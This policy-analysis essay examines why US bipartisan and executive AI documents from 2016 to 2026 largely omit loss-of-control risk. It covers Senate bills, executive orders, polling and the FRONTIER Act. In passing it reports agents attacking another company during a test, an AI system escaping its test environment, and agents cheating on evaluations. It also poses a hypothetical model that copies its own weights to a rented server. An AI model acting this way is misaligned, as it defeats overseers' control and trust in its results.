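Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, took a more hopeful view of unanimity. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011), he wrote that more than two-thirds of the more than 50 national security commissions he studied issued unanimous final reports, and that commissions can promote "ideas that do not have a home in either camp."

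One of Tama's examples is the Iraq Study Group, five Republicans and five Democrats who agreed on a strategy for the Iraq war in 2006. They proposed moving American troops from combat to training, withdrawing them gradually and talking directly to Iran and Syria. President Bush rejected the main proposals, even though five prominent members of his own party had signed the plan. A compromise among ten people can differ a good deal from one their parties would accept.

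Tama gives several reasons why commissioners agree. Many are retired and have no election to win. They spend dozens of hours together in private, which members of congressional committees rarely do. They also know that a divided report will carry little weight, whereas a legislator can win publicity by breaking ranks. Twelve of the eighteen members of the 2010 fiscal commission were sitting members of Congress, and only eleven of the eighteen approved its final proposals.

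Other panels of sitting members have done worse. Two joint committees in 2018, on the budget process and on pension plans, failed to recommend any reforms, according to the Congressional Institute's *Select Committee on Congressional Reform Issues First Set of Recommendations* (2019). That select committee did much better, and The Fulcrum's *Modernization committee advances 29 more proposals for fixing Congress* describes a later round of its recommendations as unanimous. But it dealt with how Congress runs itself, where neither party's voters had much to lose.

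A high rate of unanimity is weak evidence against the lowest-common-denominator argument, because a vague report is easy to sign. What governments did with the reports is better evidence. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book with a reply, Tama conceded that others had already proposed most of what commissions recommend. A commission often adds a "veneer of bipartisan credibility." Officials had discussed a single director for the intelligence agencies since at least 1971, but the idea gained momentum only after the 9/11 Commission endorsed it unanimously.

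The same roundtable discusses a less favorable review by Amy Zegart, which found that little came of the proposals of twelve panels on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the September 11 attacks. Tama argues that the results differ because most of those panels worked without a crisis to force action, and because Zegart counted only proposals that agencies had carried out, while Tama counted those the government had adopted. Tama's own sample is limited to national security commissions, and Tama notes that reforms in that field seldom affect voters' living standards.

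The AI commissions fit Tama's account fairly well. NSCAI's members were unanimous, yet they were willing to consider sharing weapons safeguards with Russia and China, which would be risky for an elected official of either party to propose. The House task force, made up entirely of sitting members, produced a much more cautious text. But commissioners who don't face voters can also agree on bold proposals that aren't safety measures. All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission backed a crash program to build AGI without attaching any safety conditions.

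### Four senators and four kinds of weapon

If the need for agreement among many people removes loss of control from policy documents, small groups whose members chose one another should be more likely to keep it. In April 2024, a month before the Senate Roadmap came out, four senators sent their own plan to the group writing it. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

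Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) went much further than the Roadmap. It covered future models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if they were general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering. Developers would notify a federal oversight body before training such a model, protect it against theft and obtain a license before release. A riskier model might get a license only for limited use or vetted customers.

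The license evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a statement from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney mentioned enormous risks to "our humanity at large," but described the aim as stopping foreign adversaries and other bad actors from misusing AI. King also spoke of misuse. The senators took catastrophic risk seriously, but only where a person causes it on purpose.

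The senators invited comments by May 17, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) submitted its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that day. The response praised the framework but urged the senators to cover the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems, which could be catastrophic even when well-meaning people use them.

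The group didn't take the advice, and on December 19, two days after the House task force reported, it introduced the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The official copy from the U.S. Senate (2024) lists a fifth sponsor, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to write mandatory evaluations for frontier models. The framework had only left out risks other than CBRN and cyber, but the bill specified that the office "may not require" tests for them.

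The bill's measure of danger also excluded loss of control. Officials would have estimated how well a person could create a chemical threat, for example, without the model, and then how much more the person could do with it. That comparison doesn't cover a model that acts without a user. The office would also have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, so it could have reported on loss of control but not required companies to test for it.

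The bill was strict within its limits. The office could prohibit a model's release, and anyone who knowingly released it anyway could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. But the sponsors had dropped the framework's requirement that developers get a license before releasing a model. Instead, a developer had to test the model and notify the office, which could then intervene. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

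The bill omits loss of control even though MIRI had raised it in writing. This is better evidence of filtering than if no one had asked for it to be included, but it doesn't prove that anyone used a veto. The bill's findings cite agencies, commissions and Senate testimony on weapons and national security, and the sponsors may all have found that evidence more convincing than warnings about autonomous systems.

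### Two senators and loss of control

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" in seven ways, including an AI system that pursues goals its designers didn't intend and one that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms." It separately defines scheming as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

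Parts of the definition are far too broad. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," so a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would technically qualify. The bill also lists a serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets as an "adverse AI incident," alongside loss of control. This breadth may have helped the senators agree, since each could find his own concerns there.

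Developers of systems above the 10^26 threshold would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

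However, the bill sets no passing score. If the department found that a model hid its abilities and resisted shutdown, the department could recommend ways to contain the model, but the developer could still legally release it.

| | Romney group's framework (April 2024) | Romney group's bill (December 2024) | S. 2938 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Four senators | Five senators | Two senators |
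| Loss of control | Absent | Absent, and outside any required test | Subject of a legal duty |
| Main duty on developers | Obtain a license before release | Test for CBRN and cyber risks and notify the government | Join federal testing and hand over materials |
| Could officials stop a release because of test results? | Yes, by refusing a license | Yes, for CBRN and cyber risks | No |

So none of the three plans would have let officials keep a model off the market because it resisted shutdown in a test.

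Loss of control reached the top level of treatment when only two senators, Hawley and Blumenthal, had to agree, as one would expect from the lowest-common-denominator argument. But the Roadmap and the Romney framework also came from small groups that had formed by choice, and both left it out. The group's membership seems to have mattered more than its size. Timing may have mattered too, since Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their bill more than a year after the Romney framework. A bill by two like-minded senators is also weak evidence of what sixty would accept, and Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote in September 2026.

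### What has passed by wide margins

In 2025, the Take It Down Act passed the Senate without a recorded objection and the House by 409 votes to 2. The law gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent.

On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. The House had already passed a version of the moratorium. The Senate's version was milder and would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

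Republican opponents of the moratorium said it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, co-sponsored the amendment with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell similarly defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. These arguments covered everyday harms and states' powers but did not mention catastrophic risk.

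The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. Blackburn had worked out a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes Cantwell's complaint that the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers." After that deal collapsed, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, the vote came during a 27-hour session, and the Senate then passed the whole bill 51 to 50. With so few votes to spare, Republican leaders could not ignore even a few objectors in their own party.

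In this case, the power to block protected regulation, because a veto favors whatever is already in place, and by 2025 that included many state AI laws. Three months later, California enacted its law on frontier models, with duties that cover models evading control. Senators who wanted to protect children and the victims of deepfakes had also left states free to act on this danger, which the senators hadn't discussed.

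Three features might explain why these measures did so well: visible victims, a basis in existing law and low cost to industry. The Take It Down Act had all three. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it, most states already had laws on such images, and large platforms had systems for removing content. The vote to strip the moratorium also involved visible victims and existing laws, but it removed a measure that had been the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). So low cost to industry helps but isn't essential, at least when senators are only keeping laws that already exist.

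A bill can have all three features and still not pass. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, from March 2026, lists a bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, against using AI to impersonate people for fraud. Fraud has many victims and is already illegal, and few legitimate companies would lose anything if the bill passed. It had not advanced past introduction when the tracker was published.

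In 2024 loss of control had none of the three features. No one could point to a person it had hurt, no existing statute dealt with it, and the cost of testing would have fallen on a few influential companies. CBRN misuse had no known AI-related victims either, but decades of law and several agencies already dealt with it, which may be why the Romney group could agree on it.

### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

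Voters in the two parties are closer together on loss of control than the joint reports suggest. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) describes a survey that asked 1,007 likely voters directly about loss of control. The Star-Telegram reported a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger regulation. Other figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

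| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center, June 2025 |
| Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% | Tech.co, 2026 |
| Developers shouldn't build AI until they can control it | 84% | 83% | Tech.co, 2026 |
| The government should formally review models before wide release | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram, June 2026 |
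| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow, September 2026 |
| AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research, October 2026 |

The highest figures are somewhat suspect, because few people would tell a pollster that developers should build AI they can't control, and agreeing that they shouldn't requires nothing of anyone. The parties differ more on the questions about pace and regulation, where a yes implies that somebody has to slow down or submit to review.

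The gap between the parties also widens when a question involves a rival goal. In the September poll, similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI. But Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In a Politico poll that month, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents split over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind, and that many of President Trump's voters wanted to keep the lead. In a May Fox News survey (2026), six in ten Democrats favored coordinating AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans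 preferred to act alone.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. They may be reacting to who runs the government, and a Democrat who wants strict rules could still hesitate to let the Trump administration enforce them.

Evidence on officeholders is older but similar. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that local policymakers from the two parties expected fairly similar effects from AI but differed more on what to do. Republicans were less supportive of regulation, though by 2023 most of them backed it.

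If joint documents kept whatever voters in both parties accept, loss of control would be one of the safest subjects to include, and environmental harm would be much harder to keep. In Congress, some of the sharpest disagreement is among Republicans. Hawley and Obernolte have sponsored bills that cover loss of control, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is working with Ted Lieu on a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person can activate, Solender reported. Speaker Johnson and President Trump have resisted new rules, and they have more power to stop a bill than any of its sponsors has to advance it. Blocking a bill may also do them little political harm, because Navigator Research found that Americans still rank AI below inflation and the economy.

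## Do White House documents, which need no opposing votes, keep more?

If joint reports omit loss of control because the parties bargain over the text, White House documents should mention it more often, since the opposing party cannot remove it.

White House documents sometimes keep more safety concerns than bipartisan ones do. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the results of tests for self-replicating AI, which went further than either of Congress's main bipartisan reports did a year later. But other presidential orders left out loss of control, even though they needed no opposing votes. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

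### The Obama report and the first Trump order

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Obama administration in October 2016, describes how machines might design better machines until people could no longer understand or control them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Loss of control therefore rates "explained" on the five-step scale, higher than in the Senate Roadmap or the House task force report.

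The officials then wrote that distant worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy," as quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). They expected general AI to be decades away and argued that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. They said government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems it already had, and fund research on the later ones.

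That reasoning supports research grants but not measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as requiring a developer to prove that it can shut a model down. No model in 2016 was worth testing in that way, so the officials gave up little by relying on that reasoning.

The White House took AI safety research seriously. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), its documents discussed the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a paper on how to prevent accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because the quickest route runs through it. President Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off, but he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it was getting close.

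President Trump's Executive Order 13859, signed in February 2019, does not discuss superintelligent or general AI. Its central claim is that "continued American leadership in AI is of paramount importance" to the country's economy and security. It mentions safety mainly as something agencies should protect while they remove barriers to testing and using AI. The order covers research, data, technical standards and training, which few people in either party oppose, and Biden left it in force.

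### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered a much wider range of concerns. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such risks are helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation."

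The definition determined which companies had to report to the government. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to have the commerce secretary require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation."

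The interim threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations, or a thousand times fewer for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order also covered any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to train a model at the 10^26 threshold, and in practice it would take longer.

Loss of control therefore reached the top level of the scale, but the reporting duty was weak. A company had to report only the self-replication tests it had conducted, so one that had run none had nothing to report. Officials gained no power to stop a release. NIST's guidance, once ready, would replace the interim list. The title of the July 2024 draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, suggests that officials were already concentrating on dangerous users.

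The order's opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and threats to national security, but doesn't mention AI escaping control. The order required the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, but not for detecting deception by a model. Although the order is very long, it addresses loss of control only in part of one definition and one item in a reporting list.

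Not needing Republican votes probably helped Biden keep safety concerns in his October 2023 executive order, but earlier company commitments also helped. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments that July, including one to test whether models could copy themselves. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced commitments from eight more in September. The order's reporting requirement partly made mandatory what the leading developers had already promised to do.

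A year later, in October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It told the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior," and whether it could automate the development of other models with such abilities.

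This dealt with loss of control more practically than the 2023 definition did, because it named a body to do the testing and gave it a 180-day deadline. It was also weaker, because a company could decline to be tested. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic two months earlier, and it published results for a model from each by the end of the year.

### What the second Trump administration kept

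The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Neither complaint had much to do with models evading control. But the order combined civil rights, labor protections and frontier testing, so revoking it for any reason removed all three. The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it.

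Trump didn't cancel the memorandum that day, but told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The order required officials to find and undo any agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy. It contains nothing about catastrophic risk or loss of control.

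The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more receptive to safety concerns than its title, "Winning the Race," suggests. The law firm Wiley's *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation* (2025) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under innovation, the plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends a research program on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

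The Plan's reason was that the armed forces can't easily use a system whose behavior they can't predict, much as NSCAI had argued in 2021. Specialists use "AI control" to mean methods for preventing harm from a model that may be working against its operators, but a general reader would take it to mean reliability. The surrounding text describes unpredictable models but not models that escape, so on a strict reading the Plan names loss of control without recommending anything about it.

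The Plan explicitly warned that frontier models might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and CBRN weapons or explosives. It recommended that the government work with developers to evaluate their models for these risks. It also proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Biden's order had started similar work on screening.

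In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Trump also asked advisers to draft a federal law preempting many of them, but told them to spare state laws on child safety. The order did not list laws on catastrophic risk, including California's, among the exceptions. Although no Democrat had a say in the order, it spared laws against the same everyday harm to children that senators of both parties had defended in the 99–1 vote that July.

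### One institute, three names

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after the 2023 order. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May 2025 that the new administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. The administration had dropped the word by June 3, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." FedScoop nevertheless described the center's main role as "more or less the same."

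The center's third name came from a White House order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," or SI, throughout the executive branch. According to the Commerce Department, the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

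The order will also make counts of the word "superintelligence" harder to interpret. The Obama report used the word for a possible future danger, but from October 2026, a search of executive documents will pick up notices about ordinary software.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, shows what lasted through both changes. The center is still the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, a role that Biden's memorandum gave the institute. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models. Its stated focus is "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

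That focus omits the autonomous malicious behavior that Biden's memorandum listed. The page mentions "covert, malicious behavior," but only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. NSCAI made the same shift from a general danger to a foreign one with autonomous weapons. But the words "such as" leave room for other risks, and the center's research blog has a post about AI agents cheating on evaluations, so its staff haven't ignored models that behave deceptively.

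### Testing before release in 2026

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the center review their models before release, according to Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing. Mondaq attributes the change of direction to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

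The order's own text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than "pre-release testing" suggests. Its key sentence on advanced AI concedes that such capabilities "introduce new national security considerations." The process then has these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks.
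2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

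Every step for developers is voluntary, and the "up to 30 days" period could be as short as one day. By its own terms, the order doesn't authorize a mandatory license or permit. Only hacking ability makes a model "covered," so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't qualify, although the center could still test it under its own agreements.

Loss of control does not appear. The closest passage directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents." That fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal records much better than it fits what happened the following month, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being told to.

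Democrats had no power to remove anything from this order, but its drafters still had to satisfy people outside government. Trump had planned to sign a version on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects." Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that the postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and technology executives. The period of government access fell from as much as 90 days to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

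It is less clear how much else changed, since *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the earlier draft nearly identical to the signed order. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the draft covered loss of control. The episode is evidence that industry can weaken a remedy without any bargaining between political parties, but not that industry removed loss of control from the order.

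### A framework nobody can read

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't reveal the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed at the White House, who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models. Companies that attended a meeting in early August couldn't photograph the document and were relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the document was still secret in September.

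The White House can keep a framework secret because an executive document needs no vote. Anyone can read a bill, but outsiders can't tell whether the "national security risks" in this framework include a model evading its developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence," and a secret framework requires much the same faith in the testing.

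The administration has also acted without any published document. In September it asked that American agencies review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It had earlier temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing but evidently still leaves room for other kinds of pressure.

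### The "hoax" posts and the safety pact

That article was about a series of posts by Trump on September 14, 2026. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reported that Trump compared the warnings to those about climate change. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that this made the debate over AI safety personal.

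Fifteen days later, the White House announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply.

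The posts and the accord contradict each other less than they seem to, because someone can dismiss the idea of AI conquering the world and still worry about agents that break into other companies' servers, a loss of control without catastrophe. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World," as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported. By early November, according to the White House, he had formally established the force and commissioned a council of science and technology advisers to report on AI's risks.

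Under Tsebelis's theory of veto players, a president who holds the only veto can move policy a long way in either direction. Biden put a duty related to loss of control into effect without Congress. But the orders of 2019, January 2025 and June 2026 all left that risk out. The need for agreement between parties can't explain those omissions, because a president who wants to include a risk in an order can do so without the other party's votes.

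### What outlasted the change of party

| Measure | Under Biden | Under Trump, by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A federal center for testing models | Set up after the 2023 order | Kept, with two changes of name |
| Voluntary tests before release | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Extended to Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| Cyber, biological and chemical weapons as testing priorities | In the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum | Kept |
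| Safety pledges by companies | Fifteen companies in 2023 | A new pact in September 2026 |
| Compulsory reports on training and test results | In force from 2023 | Ended in January 2025 |
| Evading human control as part of a legal definition | In the 2023 order | Ended in January 2025 |

Everything that lasted was either voluntary or concerned with weapons and hacking. The companies had already accepted the voluntary measures, so the new administration gave up little by keeping them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traced the center's current testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks directly to the process Biden's officials set up. The idea of a model evading control survived outside the White House, in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. California's law binds developers more firmly than Biden's order did, and the FRONTIER Act would too if passed.

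The center has survived on paper but has not stayed strong. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the ABC News article on its staff. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

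Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration more recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. For now, a commerce secretary could close the center as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Congress could resolve some of this uncertainty by writing the center into law, as committees in both chambers have voted to do.

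## What brings a dropped risk back into bipartisan bills?

The House task force's 2024 report used the word "catastrophic" once. The task force's Republican chair, Rep. Jay Obernolte, has since led two bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk. On June 4, 2026, he and Rep. Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a 74-page bill that covers only frontier models.

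The sponsors still presented AI policy as a contest. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office, Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive." Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the country needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries. Competitiveness framing alone therefore can't have kept catastrophic risk out in 2024, since sponsors used the same framing for a bill about it in 2026.

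### From the June draft to the July bill

The same six House members, three from each party, backed both texts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main terms, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) covers its enforcement and whistleblower sections.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and more | Frontier models |
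| Size of a catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same figures, with "serious" injury |
| Developers that must publish a risk plan | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
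| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The new revenue test matters for companies that spend heavily before they sell much. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion training models but earned only $60 million would not have had to publish a plan under the draft, but the FRONTIER Act would cover it.

Dropping the whistleblower section is harder to justify. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could report an incident to the Commerce Department confidentially, but an engineer whose employer found out would have no new protection against dismissal.

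### What counts as a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, in deaths, injuries or damage, and by three ways a model could cause it. The first is helping with weapons, such as helping a terrorist culture a dangerous virus. The second is autonomous crime, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers without meaningful human oversight. The third is "evading control," such as a model copying itself off its developer's servers. In each case, it must be foreseeable that a single incident would lead to the harm, so evading control is not enough by itself.

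The bill has a separate list of "critical safety incidents," which developers must report:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

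Loss of control has no such conditions, so it counts even during a test. But the bill doesn't define the term, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 defines it in seven ways. A company could argue that an agent that left its test network for an hour was never out of control, because engineers could have stopped it at any time. The Commerce Department would have to settle such disputes through regulations or enforcement.

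### A model that escapes and harms nobody

Suppose one of the largest developers uses an unreleased model to write software. The model copies its own weights to a rented server in another state. Engineers find the copy two days later and delete it. Nobody is hurt, and the server costs $900.

| Possible duty under the FRONTIER Act | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Yes. The harm doesn't matter, and the copied weights may be a second ground for reporting |
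| Report to law enforcement within 24 hours | No. This requires an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Follow the response procedure in the company's own risk plan | Yes |
| Obtain an extra outside assessment | If the Commerce Department asks for one |
| Stop using the model | Only if the commerce secretary orders it after finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Tell the public about the escape | No |

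The 72 hours begin when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the two days before the discovery don't count. Missing the deadline could cost up to $1 million a day.

The last row is in some tension with what Houchin said when the bill came out. An AI system had broken out of its testing environment that week, and she called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." But the bill makes incident reports confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive them, and Congress would get an annual summary, the first by January 2028, that combines the details and omits the companies' names.

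A harmless escape could still justify an emergency order, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers possible future harm. If the model in the example had also shown that it could disable power stations, officials might reasonably find that another escape could kill more than 50 people. Without such evidence, the law would treat the escape as an incident to report and investigate.

The single-incident test leaves out harm that builds up across separate incidents. If unsupervised agents carried out 3,000 unrelated frauds that took $500,000 each, the losses would come to $1.5 billion, but no one fraud would approach the threshold. The test would also leave out the deaths if a model's faulty control of medical equipment killed two patients in each of 40 hospitals over a year. The bill doesn't define "incident," so a court might treat a coordinated campaign as one event, though probably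 not frauds with nothing in common except the model. A stock market crash wouldn't count, because the bill excludes falls in share value from property damage.

Almost any widely used model would contribute to more than $1 billion in losses somewhere, so without such a test, a law aimed at disasters would become a general law on AI harm. But the test might also prevent officials from acting on a danger that grows through many small failures.

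### Who checks the developers

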